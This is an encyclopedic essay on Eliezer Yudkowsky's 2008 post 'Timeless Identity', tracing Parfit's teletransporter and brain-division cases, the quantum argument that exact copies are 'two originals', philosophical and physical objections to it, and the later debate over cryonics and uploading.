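# Yudkowsky's "Timeless Identity" and the rationalist reception of Parfit on copies

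## Parfit's teletransporter and the debate before 2008

"Timeless Identity" is an essay on personal identity that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in June 2008. He argues from quantum physics that a person does not consist of particular atoms, so an exact copy of someone is as much that person as the original is. He takes his cases from the British philosopher Derek Parfit but disagrees with some of Parfit's conclusions. The essay ends by urging readers to sign up for cryonics, the preservation of a person at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival.

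Yudkowsky writes about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Timeless Identity" first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human thinking, written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched the discussion site LessWrong, and his earlier posts moved there. Its regular readers, who tend to call themselves rationalists, did much of the later arguing about copies. But the argument is older than either site, and most of its vocabulary comes from Parfit.

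### Two kinds of sameness

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts by distinguishing qualitative identity, being exactly alike, from numerical identity, being one and the same thing. Ordinary speech blurs the two. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was yesterday, but it is still the same ball. People who say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident mean that this one man has changed a great deal. When people wonder whether they will be alive next year, they are asking about numerical identity.

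Parfit considers two main answers to the question of what makes a person now and a person later numerically the same. On the Physical Criterion, enough of the brain must continue to exist as the brain of a living person. On the Psychological Criterion, the mental life must continue, and here Parfit distinguishes two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding a belief. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, where "strong" means that the links over any day number at least half of what nearly every actual person has over a day. The definition uses chains because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness isn't. A man of fifty, for example, has thousands of links to himself yesterday but rather few to himself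 at thirty.

Parfit defines Relation R as connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Whether a copy qualifies depends on which causes count. The narrow version of the Psychological Criterion requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. A wider version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause.

Both criteria are forms of what Parfit calls Reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence just consists in such physical and psychological facts. The opposing view is that personal identity depends on something further, such as a soul.

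### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit tests these views with an imagined machine. A traveller on Earth enters a cubicle and presses a green button. A scanner destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record goes by radio to Mars, where a replicator builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The person who steps out on Mars seems to remember pressing the button and has the cut on the upper lip from that morning's shave.

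Some readers think teletransportation is just the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller has died and a stranger with the traveller's memories has appeared on Mars. The criteria of identity also give different results: the replica is the traveller under the two wider psychological versions, but somebody else under the Physical Criterion and the narrow psychological one.

Parfit then changes the story to give the branch-line case. After years of such trips, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner records the blueprint without destroying the body, and that the traveller can talk to the replica on Mars by video link. But the new scanner damages the heart, so the person on Earth will die within days, while the replica can expect to live another forty years. The replica tries to console the traveller by saying that he loves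 the same wife, will look after the same children and will finish the same half-written book. The traveller admits that this helps only a little.

The second story is a problem for anyone who accepted teletransportation in the first. The replica and the process that builds him are the same in both. But in the second the original survives, and there are plainly two people, since pinching one causes the other no pain. One might conclude that the replica was someone else in the first story too.

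Some philosophers would reject such cases from the start. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's complaint that these stories rely on our words having more meaning than past needs have given them. Parfit answers that most people respond to the stories with strong beliefs about themselves, not about words. That seems a fair defence of using the cases to find out what people believe. It would be a weaker defence of trusting those beliefs, but Parfit mostly doesn't trust them, and his next set of cases is meant to show why.

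### Replacing the cells

In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of a person's cells, in a single operation, with exact duplicates. At 1 per cent it's hard to believe that the patient has died. At 50 per cent half the original brain and body remains, and at 99 per cent almost none of it does. At 100 per cent the surgeons destroy everything and build a replica out of new matter, which is teletransportation without the journey. (Slow replacement is a different matter. A wooden ship can lose all its original planks over fifty years of repairs and remain one ship throughout.)

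Suppose someone thinks that the 1 per cent patient survives and that the 100 per cent replica is a different person. If every case must have a yes or no answer, then there is a critical percentage at which a few cells make the difference between life and death. Nobody could ever find this percentage, even by performing the operations, because whoever wakes up will sincerely claim to be the patient at every percentage.

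One response is to hold that the patient survives in every case, including the last, and Parfit thinks most people find this the least implausible option. To rule it out, he describes a further range of cases, the Combined Spectrum, in which the new cells match those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty instead of the patient's own. Early in the range, the patient wakes up with a few of Garbo's apparent memories and a new liking for acting. At the far end, the surgeons have destroyed the patient and built a replica of Garbo, and nobody would say that the patient is still there. So either the range contains a sharp boundary between survival and death that nobody could discover, or in the middle of the range there is no fact about whether the patient survives.

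Parfit chooses the second. He grants that a hidden line is coherent but finds it harder to believe than the alternative, so his argument is one of comparative plausibility, not a proof. He also assumes that memory and character depend on the state of the brain. If a soul carried them instead, surgeons would at some point find that one more replacement abruptly turned the patient into someone psychologically quite different. Parfit thinks the evidence might have supported this view but doesn't.

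### Empty questions

In the middle cases, then, "Is it still the same person?" is what Parfit calls an empty question. He compares it to a question about a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover this case and the members don't care, nothing determines whether they have revived the old club or founded a new one just like it. Someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules isn't missing any fact, because "same club" and "new club" describe the same events.

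A question is empty when its answers don't describe different things that might happen. It can still have a best answer, if one description fits our concepts better than the others. Parfit does not say that every question about identity is empty. On the branch line there are two people, and it makes a real difference which of them will feel a pain. In the simple case, where the scanner destroys the original, he thinks there is no such difference. There will be someone on Mars exactly like the traveller, whose mind is continuous with the traveller's through an unusual cause, and there is nothing more to discover.

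Parfit admits that this is hard to accept about oneself. In his short 1987 paper *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he writes, "Ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica." On this view, people never had the deep extra fact that they fear losing in the machine.

### The argument from division

If questions of identity can be empty, it would be odd for identity to be what matters. Parfit's main argument that it isn't comes from a case he credits to the philosopher David Wiggins. A man is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, remember his life and have his character. The argument runs roughly as follows.

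1. A man survives if surgeons move his whole brain into a new body. Getting a new body is the extreme case of getting a new heart.
2. People have survived strokes that put one hemisphere of the brain out of action. So the man would also survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. (Parfit assumes that this man's two halves have equal abilities.)
3. In the actual operation both transplants succeed. Lefty and Righty have equally good claims to be the man, so nothing could make him one of them and not the other.
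4. He can't be numerically identical to both. If he were Lefty and he were also Righty, then Lefty would be Righty, and they are two people, who might meet on a tennis court years later and fail to recognise each other.
5. So the best description is that he is neither.
6. But his relation to Lefty is exactly what it would have been if the other half had ended up on the floor, and in that case he would have survived. Nothing is missing from it. The same goes for Righty. Having two such successors can't be as bad as having none.
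7. So a man can lose his identity and keep what makes survival worth wanting. Identity is not what matters, and what he keeps is Relation R.

The operation will probably never be possible, because nobody could divide the lower brain without wrecking it, but Parfit calls this a merely technical obstacle. He thinks the strange part, one stream of consciousness becoming two, has already happened. After surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres of some patients with severe epilepsy, psychologists could show a different question in each half of the visual field and get a different written answer from each hand.

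A philosopher can resist the argument at step 4. David Lewis proposed that two people had shared the body all along and the operation only separated them. Parfit calls the proposal ingenious but thinks it distorts the concept of a person too far. The move from step 6 to step 7 is probably more contested. Parfit writes personal identity as a sum, PI = R + U, where U stands for uniqueness, the fact that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. A critic can say that U is what makes R valuable. Parfit replies that what matters most about a person's relation to a successor must lie in the relation itself, which a second successor elsewhere doesn't change. He allows U a little weight, because Lefty and Righty would both want to write the same book and would both love the same woman.

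Bernard Williams had used nearly the same principle against psychological accounts of identity. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from the book published in an anthology, Parfit illustrates the objection with a second receiving station on Io, a moon of Jupiter. If identity is R without branching, the traveller wakes up on Mars and lives there until scientists on Io build another replica from the same signal. At that moment the traveller ceases to exist, though nobody on Mars notices anything. Williams concluded that the psychological account is wrong. Parfit keeps the principle but applies it to what matters instead of to identity. He argues that the relation between the traveller and the person on Mars is as good as it was before, and that the second replica changes only whether we call that relation identity.

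Parfit then returns to the branch line and claims that the dying traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He compares it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves people awake for an hour but wipes out all memory of the second half. During that half-hour the taker is also on a mental branch line, since no thought or decision will carry over. Parfit had taken such pills himself and once found, under his razor, a letter he had written during the missing half-hour. Hardly anyone would call this dying, but a critic could say that the pill isn't frightening precisely because the same body wakes up in the morning. Parfit concedes that the branch line is among the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also limits the claim to brief overlaps. If the replica had been living his own life for forty years, the dying man would have much less to console him.

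### The Extropians list

People also debated exact copies outside universities, on the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Yudkowsky joined in 1996 and first became known as a writer there. In *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008), a post from the series that led up to "Timeless Identity", he described the list's standard question, which was whether a physical replica of a person, with different atoms of the same kinds in the same places, would be the same person or just a copy. He wrote that the debate flared up at least once a year, always with the same arguments and counterarguments. He had tried a one-line answer from quantum mechanics on the list, without success.

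This recollection comes from someone who took part in the debate and thought one side was plainly right. In a comment that Yudkowsky quotes, Stirling Westrup, another reader of the list, similarly recalled many discussions of what one can change in a brain while keeping the same person, and few useful results. Parfit's account would explain the stalemate fairly well. If the original is gone and everyone agrees about the atoms, the memories and the causes, then "same person" and "just a copy" describe the same outcome, and no argument about the facts can decide between them. Yudkowsky, however, thought that this was a real question and that physics answered it.

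In September 1997, the computer engineer Wei Dai joined the list and raised a different sort of question, which he later called a "copying related probability question". Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both joined the discussion. In problems of this kind, someone is about to become two people, one of whom will see red and the other green, and has to work out what to expect. Parfit is less help here, because his book is mainly about what to care about in such a case. If "Which of them shall I be?" is an empty question, it's not clear what the probabilities would refer to. Dai recalled the exchange in a 2009 comment under Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* and remarked that they were still trying to work it out twelve years later.

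## 2008: the argument from physics and the objections to it

Yudkowsky thought physics could end the dispute that the Extropians list kept repeating. In April 2008 he began a series of posts explaining quantum mechanics to readers without a physics background, and on 3 June he applied it to persons in *Timeless Identity*. As premises and a conclusion, the argument comes to something like this:

1. At the most basic level, the world consists of configurations, which record what kinds of particle are where. They don't record which particle is which.
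2. So there is no fact about whether an atom in someone's body is the same atom as before or another atom of the same kind.
3. People who call the traveller on Earth the original and the one on Mars a copy rely on such a fact, because they think only one body contains the original atoms.
4. Nothing else about the two bodies could make one of them the original.
5. So neither has the better claim. In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no copy; there are two originals."

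Yudkowsky argues at length for the first two premises. He doesn't state the fourth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and most of the good objections are to that premise.

### Configurations and the half-silvered mirror

Quantum mechanics assigns each configuration a number called an amplitude. The probability of finding that configuration is the square of the amplitude's size. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (or complex), so two of them can cancel.

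Write ψ(x₁, x₂) for the amplitude of finding two particles of the same kind at positions x₁ and x₂. The rule for such particles is

ψ(x₁, x₂) = ±ψ(x₂, x₁).

The plus sign holds for bosons, such as photons, and the minus sign for fermions, such as electrons and protons. Squaring removes the sign, so exchanging the two positions doesn't change any probability. But with the minus sign, if x₁ and x₂ are the same, the amplitude equals its own negative and must be zero, so two fermions never occupy the same state. Yudkowsky leaves the minus sign out of his series as a mathematical complication that doesn't affect the point about identity.

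In *Can You Prove Two Particles Are Identical?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that experiments can show two particles to be exactly alike, because in a quantum universe exact likeness changes how often different outcomes occur. An imaginary philosopher called Bob objects that a better instrument might reveal a difference tomorrow. Yudkowsky answers that Bob would be right in a classical universe.

Yudkowsky's example, from *Joint Configurations* (2008), uses a half-silvered mirror, which reflects half the light and lets the other half through. Two photons arrive at the same moment from opposite sides. They leave on different sides if both reflect or both pass straight through. *Fundamental properties of beam-splitters in classical and quantum optics* (2023) gives amplitudes for a suitable mirror of 1/√2 for a photon to reflect and i/√2 for it to pass through, where i is the square root of −1.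 So the amplitude for both reflecting is 1/2, and the amplitude for both passing through is (i/√2)² = −1/2.

If the two routes lead to the same configuration, physicists add the amplitudes and then square the sum, but if the routes lead to different configurations, they square each amplitude before adding.

| Photons | Calculation | Probability of leaving on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | (1/2 − 1/2)² | 0 |
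| Distinguishable | (1/2)² + (−1/2)² | 1/2 |

Identical photons always leave together, half the time on one side and half on the other. Yudkowsky remarked that he hadn't done the experiment himself, but Chung Ki Hong, Zheyu Ou and Leonard Mandel demonstrated the effect at the University of Rochester in 1987. If one photon arrives noticeably later, the two become distinguishable and leave on different sides half the time, as *An Easier-To-Align Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference Demonstration* (2023) explains. Giving them different polarisations has the same effect.

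Yudkowsky mistakenly left out the factors of 1/√2, so his probabilities don't add up to one unless the reader rescales them, but this doesn't affect the cancellation. The LessWrong user titotal later wrote a corrected introduction, *a new intro to quantum physics with the math fixed*, complaining that readers had pointed out the mistake ten years earlier.

A commenter called IL objected that the photons might still carry tiny numbered tags that configurations ignore. Yudkowsky replied that configurations are the underlying reality, from which the appearance of particles emerges, and that finding such tags would be like finding out that apples aren't made of atoms. This is a reasonable reply to someone who adds tags for no reason, but it's weaker against theories such as David Bohm's, which give every particle a definite position and path at all times and still predict the same results at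 the mirror. So the experiment rules out a classical picture of particles, but concluding that there is no fact about which particle is which also requires assuming that the quantum description is complete.

### From photons to people

If there are no particular atoms, then having the same atoms can't be what makes someone the same person. Yudkowsky adds another argument in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*. A brain never exactly repeats its state, because every new memory and eye movement changes it. In configuration space (the space of all possible configurations), the region that describes a brain now therefore doesn't overlap the region that described it a second ago. If survival required sharing basic constituents with one's earlier self, nobody would survive a second of ordinary life. He thinks that information does continue, along with the lawful cause and effect that carries it forward.

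Yudkowsky also applies the mirror result to whole brains, arguing that two brains that matched atom for atom could in principle evolve together so that afterwards there was no fact about which had been the original. This may be right in principle, but it isn't what happens in the teletransporter. By his own account, anything sensitive to which way a particle went makes the resulting configurations distinct. A brain on Earth affects the air, the walls of the cubicle and the attendant's memory, and a brain on Mars leaves traces there, so it would be easy to find out which of the two had been on Earth all week.

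Yudkowsky finds further support in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts. It holds that an event that could go two ways goes both ways, and the people involved split into branches that no longer affect each other. Everyone in the later branches remembers the same single past, and there is no fact about which of them the earlier person "really" became. Yudkowsky thinks people who realise this happens to them all the time will be much readier to accept two originals in Parfit's story.

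That is probably true as psychology. But many physicists don't accept many-worlds, and the comparison isn't very close. In many-worlds, both branches develop from the earlier person in the same way, much as Lefty and Righty do in Parfit's case of the divided brain. In his branch-line case, one person walks out of the cubicle and a machine builds the other from a radio message. Someone can accept many-worlds and still think this difference matters.

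### Soul Swap World

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't rely on quantum physics. He imagines a world physically identical to ours, except that every five minutes each person's consciousness jumps into a random new brain. Yours might jump into Britney Spears's brain, but neither of you would mention it, because every particle, including those in your lips, moves exactly as it does in our world.

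Yudkowsky thinks this story fails for the same reason as stories about zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. If the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have only physical causes, then whatever makes people say that their consciousness continues through time is physical, and a physically identical world contains it too. A "continuing consciousness" that jumped between brains without anyone noticing would play no part in why people talk about continuing consciousness, so it couldn't be what they were talking about.

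The same reasoning applies to atoms. If atoms were little billiard balls and someone swapped every atom in a brain for an exactly similar one, disturbing the brain no more than ordinary heat does, whatever causes the feeling of continuity would go on as before. Yudkowsky concludes that probably nothing would have happened to the person. He says one could reach his conclusion this way "even in a classical universe", but he wanted the quantum argument as well because the conclusion is so counterintuitive that a brute fact of physics helps to overcome resistance.

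I think Soul Swap World is the better of the two arguments, but it works best against souls and invisible tags, which make no physical difference.

Someone who thinks survival requires the same living body is pointing to a physical difference. On that view, the replica on Mars is sincere when he reports that nothing has happened to him, but he is mistaken about his own history. Both sides would predict that he wouldn't notice.

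### The quarrel with Parfit

Yudkowsky admired *Reasons and Persons* and wrote that Parfit had got much further than the mailing lists, but he objected to particular passages. In one, Parfit writes that reductionists accept the distinction between qualitative and numerical identity. Yudkowsky answers, "This reductionist admits no such thing." He thinks a basic lesson of physics is that numerical identity doesn't exist.

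Yudkowsky therefore calls both the teletransporter and the Physical Spectrum, in which surgeons replace some percentage of a person's cells with duplicates, "physical nonsense". Both depend on a contrast between old and new matter, which he thinks does not exist. Faced with the replacement of his cells, Yudkowsky's reductionist says, "I will live; nothing happened," whereas Parfit's says that whether he will survive is an empty question and that he already knows everything there is to know.

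But something does happen in the Physical Spectrum, because surgeons destroy cells and replace them. In *Particles, Statistics and Identity in Quantum Theory*, the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks distinguishes two kinds of exchange. Moving two classical electrons into each other's positions is a physical process that a film would show. Exchanging only their supposed inner identities, without moving them, would leave no trace on film. Yudkowsky's "nothing happened" fits the second kind of exchange, but Parfit's surgeons do something much more like the first. The patient may well survive the operation, but showing this takes an argument about what survival requires.

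Rejecting numerical identity altogether also seems to go further than the physics supports, since two identical photons are still two photons. Yudkowsky allows for this with a comparison to the number 18, which has two 3s among its prime factors, although the 3s have no separate identities. The two people on Earth and Mars differ much more than the 3s do, since they are in different places and soon have different memories.

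*Timeless Identity* doesn't discuss Parfit's argument from division, and it's not clear that "I will live" answers it. If a man facing the operation says this and means that he will be both Lefty and Righty, he runs into the contradiction that Parfit pointed out. He could instead mean only that there will be people whose minds continue his in the right way. This is consistent, but it's very close to Parfit's conclusion that Relation R matters and identity doesn't. Quantum mechanics doesn't help him choose between Lefty and Righty either. Each has half of the original brain, so nobody was using atoms to decide between them.

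Parfit's Combined Spectrum, in which more and more of a patient's cells are replaced with Greta Garbo's, is a further difficulty. These replacements plainly change something, and the physics of identical particles doesn't determine whether the patient is still there in the middle cases. Yudkowsky distrusts philosophers who declare too early that a question has no answer, and he hopes for definite answers once he understands these matters. Parfit's view that the question is empty still looks like the better response here.

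### Benzene rings and continuous paths

One of the earliest objections came from Mitchell Porter, in the comments on the post. He imagined a machine that detects a benzene ring (six carbon atoms in a ring, with hydrogen attached) within a larger molecule, leaves it undamaged, and builds another elsewhere. The first ring is chemically bonded to the rest of its molecule and the second isn't, so Porter asked whether there is really no fact about which is the original. He suggested that one can tell atoms apart by their quantum correlations with their surroundings, even if they have no identities of their own.

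Yudkowsky replied, "Certainly. That's how we distinguish Eliezer from Mitchell." He thereby conceded that structure can distinguish things made of identical particles, but his example doesn't quite answer the objection, because Eliezer and Mitchell have different brains. Porter's rings are alike inside and differ in their outside connections and in how they came about, as do the traveller and the replica. A better reply would have been that these differences show which ring came first, and that coming first isn't what people care about in survival, which may be true but is a claim about values.

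Porter also doubted that particles were the right place to start, since modern physics treats fields as more basic. The physicist Matt Strassler makes the same general point in *Elementary Particles Do Not Exist (Part 1)* (2025), where he describes "particles" as ripples in fields. This view doesn't support the picture of particles as tiny solid balls, but people can follow a ripple across a pond without supposing that it consists of the same water throughout.

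A commenter on *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* (2008), Yudkowsky's summary of the series, made the related point that science doesn't rule out the view that a person has to follow a continuous path through space. The traveller's body follows such a path and the replica's doesn't, whatever happens to the atoms. The commenter didn't hold this view, and thought reason couldn't settle the choice of where to draw the boundaries of the self.

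This is a counterexample to the unstated premise that only atoms could make one body the original. Yudkowsky can ask why a gap in the path should matter if the mind after it is the same, and he can point out that the traveller's mind caused the replica's. Both are good replies, but neither depends on quantum mechanics.

### Organisms

The philosopher Eric Olson holds that people are organisms. On this view, a person survives only if the organism's life continues, and the teletransporter ends that life and starts another. The person doesn't have to keep the same atoms, because an organism takes in and loses matter throughout its life.

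Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* argues against the idea that a person could move into a computer, and applies the same reasoning to teleportation. He says the Rosetta Stone differs from a replica made today, even one that matches it atom for atom, because only the original was carved in the second century BC. He also imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself the ordeal, while the Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back. There is nothing the two societies could do differently, and Olson thinks that a theory on which their projects have the same result must be mistaken.

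Yudkowsky would presumably accept that they are equivalent and tell the British society to be kind to its guest. The physics he cites doesn't force Olson to agree, because Olson's distinction depends on the stone's history, not on tags attached to its atoms. On Parfit's view, both could be partly right. The man on Mars could be a different organism, as Olson holds, and the traveller could still have little reason to mind.

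Olson thinks these puzzles come from a deeper problem, and some of them are stronger objections to his opponents' repairs than to Yudkowsky's view. The second replica on Io already raised a problem for the rule that a person survives only if they have exactly one successor. Olson adds that, under this rule, Martians could end any of us in mid-sentence by secretly making a copy from a harmless scan. Yudkowsky avoids this result by allowing two originals, but he then has to explain how one person can become two without the contradiction about Lefty and Righty.

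### Are particles individuals?

Philosophers of physics still disagree about the premise that there are no particular atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* describes one view that quantum particles aren't individuals and another that quantum physics is compatible with individual objects. Yudkowsky's position is close to the first, which philosophers call the Received View. It holds that a collection of electrons has a definite number of members but that no member has an identity.

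Dieks rejects the Received View. In the standard mathematics for two electrons, one far to the left and one far to the right, the labels 1 and 2 each apply equally to both places. If the labels named particles, each electron would be half on the left and half on the right. Dieks concludes that the labels don't name particles. There is one electron on the left and one on the right, and physical differences such as location distinguish them. On this account, particles and their identities emerge together under suitable conditions, and a classical particle is a limiting case of a quantum one.

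Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, finds no consensus and proposes an intermediate view, in which identity over time depends on the circumstances. On this view, two electrons in separate traps are actual parts of a system, whereas the two electrons in a helium atom exist only potentially until something pulls the atom apart. Even then, nobody can say which of the emerging electrons was which before.

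If either of them is right, Yudkowsky's claim holds well within a molecule but less well between planets. Matter on Mars is so far from matter on Earth that it makes reasonable sense to say the replicator used Martian matter. This would answer the charge that Parfit's phrase "new matter" is nonsense, but it wouldn't show that new matter is bad for the traveller.

### The no-cloning theorem

The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics also seems to count against copying people. It rules out any process that takes an unknown quantum state and produces a second perfect copy while keeping the first. This is because quantum processes act on sums term by term. A machine that turns A into two As and B into two Bs must turn the combination A + B into "two As plus two Bs". Two real copies of A + B would also include terms with A in one place and B in the other, which the machine cannot produce.

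In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting human brains. He regards this as an unsolved scientific question because known physics and biology are compatible with either answer. In a LessWrong discussion, *Scott Aaronson on free will*, he said that teleportation which necessarily destroys the original doesn't trouble him, and compared it to boarding a plane in Newark and getting off in Los Angeles. He sees difficulties when the original survives and can meet the copy. If brains turned out to be uncopyable in the relevant sense, physics would allow Parfit's first story, in which the original is destroyed, but forbid the branch-line case, in which the original survives.

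The usual reply is that exact quantum states don't matter to how brains work. One reader in that discussion observed that he isn't a perfect copy of himself from one moment to the next. Aaronson accepts part of this. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, because complicated entangled states rarely last more than a few seconds even in laboratories near absolute zero. But he wants to know whether microscopic noise, for example in the sodium channels that neurons use to fire, gets amplified enough to make a brain impossible to predict even probabilistically.

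Wei Dai instead replied that even if nobody can copy a biological brain exactly, people might one day build "mockups" good enough to fool the original's friends, and those minds would face all the old puzzles about copies. Aaronson answered that perhaps only uncopyable things have experiences like ours. He thought this possibility was worth exploring but didn't claim it was true. Dai then asked how anyone could know they weren't already a mockup, and Aaronson agreed that they couldn't tell by introspection.

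For now, the reply about levels seems the stronger argument. People survive warm rooms, cups of coffee and knocks on the head, all of which alter the exact quantum state of the brain far more than a good copying machine would need to. But if Yudkowsky uses this reply, he can't also rely heavily on the mirror experiment. The photons cancel out only because they are exactly alike, and a copy that preserves only a brain's memories, character and working connections isn't exactly like the original. If such a copy is the same person, it must be because of what it preserves.

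## 2008 to 2014: cryonics, and what to expect when copied

If a person doesn't consist of particular atoms, something else has to persist from one day to the next. Yudkowsky had already suggested that this is information and its causes. In the second half of *Timeless Identity*, he identifies the information with a pattern in the brain and argues that people should therefore sign up for cryonics.

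### The braid

The title "Timeless Identity" refers to timeless physics, a view Yudkowsky took from the physicist Julian Barbour. Physicists normally describe the amplitudes of configurations as changing over time. On this view, there is one fixed set of amplitudes over all possible configurations, and nothing needs to be described as changing, because the universe is expanding and so no configuration of the whole universe ever occurs twice. People call the compressed configurations early times and the expanded ones late times.

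Yudkowsky calls timeless physics speculative, and his proposal about persons doesn't need it. Someone who thinks that time passes in the ordinary way can also say that today's brain state produces tomorrow's. If anything, timeless physics makes the proposal harder to defend, because people usually think causes come before their effects. Yudkowsky had to argue separately that one can define the direction of cause and effect without mentioning time.

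Yudkowsky pictures a person as a braid running through the space of configurations. Its strands are interactions between neighbouring configurations, not moving particles, and it has a direction because some parts cause others. The braid carries out computations, and experiences belong to those computations. No basic constituent carries over from one stretch of the braid to the next, but a description of the brain in terms of neurons and synapses would be almost the same today and tomorrow.

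Yudkowsky offered this as a guess. He wrote that he hadn't quite given up on continuity of consciousness because "I don't have anything better to cling to."

The guess is close to Parfit's Relation R in the version that allows any reliable cause. It also combines causal continuity with similarity of pattern, though either can exist without the other. A woman of eighty is causally continuous with the child she once was, but the two brains may have little in common. If a freak accident assembled an exact replica of her, the replica would have her pattern without being causally continuous with her. Yudkowsky doesn't say which matters more in such cases.

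Physics also doesn't favour the pattern over the body. Yudkowsky rejects bodily continuity because nothing persists at the basic level, but synapses aren't basic either. If a pattern of synapses can persist at a higher level of description, so can a living body. A later LessWrong discussion raised a similar worry about pain and happiness, which don't appear in fundamental physics but which nobody wants to stop caring about.

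### Fifty years in liquid nitrogen

In current cryonics, technicians vitrify the brain by filling it with a solution that turns to something like glass when cold, so that ice crystals don't form. They then store the brain in liquid nitrogen. Yudkowsky imagines someone reconstructing it fifty years later with nanotechnology, and he claims that this is less of a change than going to sleep, dreaming and forgetting the dream.

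Yudkowsky measures the fifty-year wait in Planck times to make it seem less strange. A Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to break down. He compares the wait with the average gap between successive synapse firings anywhere in the brain, generously assuming 10¹⁴ synapses that each fire 1,000 times a second.

| Interval | Seconds | Planck times |
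|---|---|---|
| Fifty years | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| Average gap between firings | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Yudkowsky says that the two are "not very different". They differ by a factor of more than 10²⁶, but he presumably means that if a person survives a pause in which nothing happens, the length of the pause shouldn't matter.

That may be right about pauses, but the brain doesn't pause between firings. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse. At 10¹⁷ firings a second, about 10¹⁴ signals would be under way at any moment, or one for every synapse. Yudkowsky himself says elsewhere in the post that physics is continuous.

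A better comparison is some heart operations, in which surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation, and instruments no longer detect any electrical activity in the brain. Patients can wake up with their memories and character intact. This is fairly good evidence that a brain's structure can preserve a person through at least a short interruption. Whether it could do so for fifty years depends on how much of the structure survives cryopreservation.

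### Does vitrification preserve enough?

The cryonics argument has a philosophical premise, that the pattern and its causes are enough for survival, and an empirical one, that vitrification preserves the pattern. Yudkowsky argues for the first at length but mostly assumes the second. Vitrification has to preserve enough for a superintelligence to work out who the person was, with no more error than the amount a person changes during a night's sleep.

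He supports this with an analogy to hard drives. He says that overwriting a drive several times doesn't securely erase it, because someone with the right tools can still detect traces of the old data, and he doubts that carefully vitrifying a brain would erase it any better. The analogy is weak, because a single overwrite is usually enough to erase a modern drive. And even if vitrification leaves traces, they may not be enough to reconstruct a particular person.

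The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Prize to challenge cryonics companies to show that their methods preserve the brain's synaptic circuitry. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), he argued that brain preservation followed by uploading (running a model of the scanned brain on a computer) would cure death. But in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he reported that after five years companies such as Alcor had failed to meet the prize's requirements, even when a third party tested their methods under ideal laboratory conditions.

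A different method won the prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and again in 2018 with a pig brain. It first fixes the brain with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place. The synapses looked well preserved under the electron microscope, but it's hard to see how anyone could restart a brain after this treatment, so a person preserved this way would probably have to come back as an upload. The tests also used healthy animals in a laboratory, whereas someone who dies unexpectedly may wait hours for the technicians while the brain deteriorates.

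A reader could accept everything Yudkowsky says about identity and still decline to sign up for cryonics. He put the cost at $300 to $2,000 a year, usually for life insurance that pays for the procedure. That could be a reasonable bet for someone who thinks the chance of revival is small. But he also wrote that most deaths result from not knowing enough about cognitive biases, futurism and quantum mechanics. That claim would require much better evidence about preservation than he gave.

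### Mark and the interrupted computation

Some people who had signed up for cryonics disagreed with Yudkowsky about the philosophy. Mark, a commenter on *Timeless Identity* and an Alcor member, wanted his contract to forbid reviving him as an upload. He accepted that particular atoms don't matter, but he thought a person continues only while the brain's computation does. He therefore believed that a scan that destroyed his brain would kill him, and that whoever woke up in the computer would be someone else with his memories.

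Mark didn't think the computation had to run without interruption. He accepted a computer that switches between several programs many times a second. But he thought that if someone saved an emulated brain to disk, turned the machine off and restarted it later, the original person would have died.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what computational continuity could mean other than causal continuity. He said that a working brain already stands still for ages between firings when measured in Planck times, and that fifty years might be a single tick on a slow enough scale. He saw no basic distinction between fast and slow computation. Another commenter found it hard to imagine anything that would survive a nanosecond gap between steps but not the quarter of an hour needed to move a hard drive to another machine.

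These are good replies if Mark's complaint was about speed, but he could say that a file on a disk isn't computing at all. A running process is physically different from a record of one. The later states still depend on the earlier ones through the record, so causal continuity holds in both cases, and Mark needed to explain why the difference should matter to survival.

Mark said that consciousness is what physical interaction feels like from the inside, and he accepted that even a rock would then have a trace of experience. That is a lot to accept to avoid uploading, and it doesn't obviously help, since the particles in the disk and the idle machine also go on interacting. Mark said that these particles fall back into thermal noise, so the coherent process has ended.

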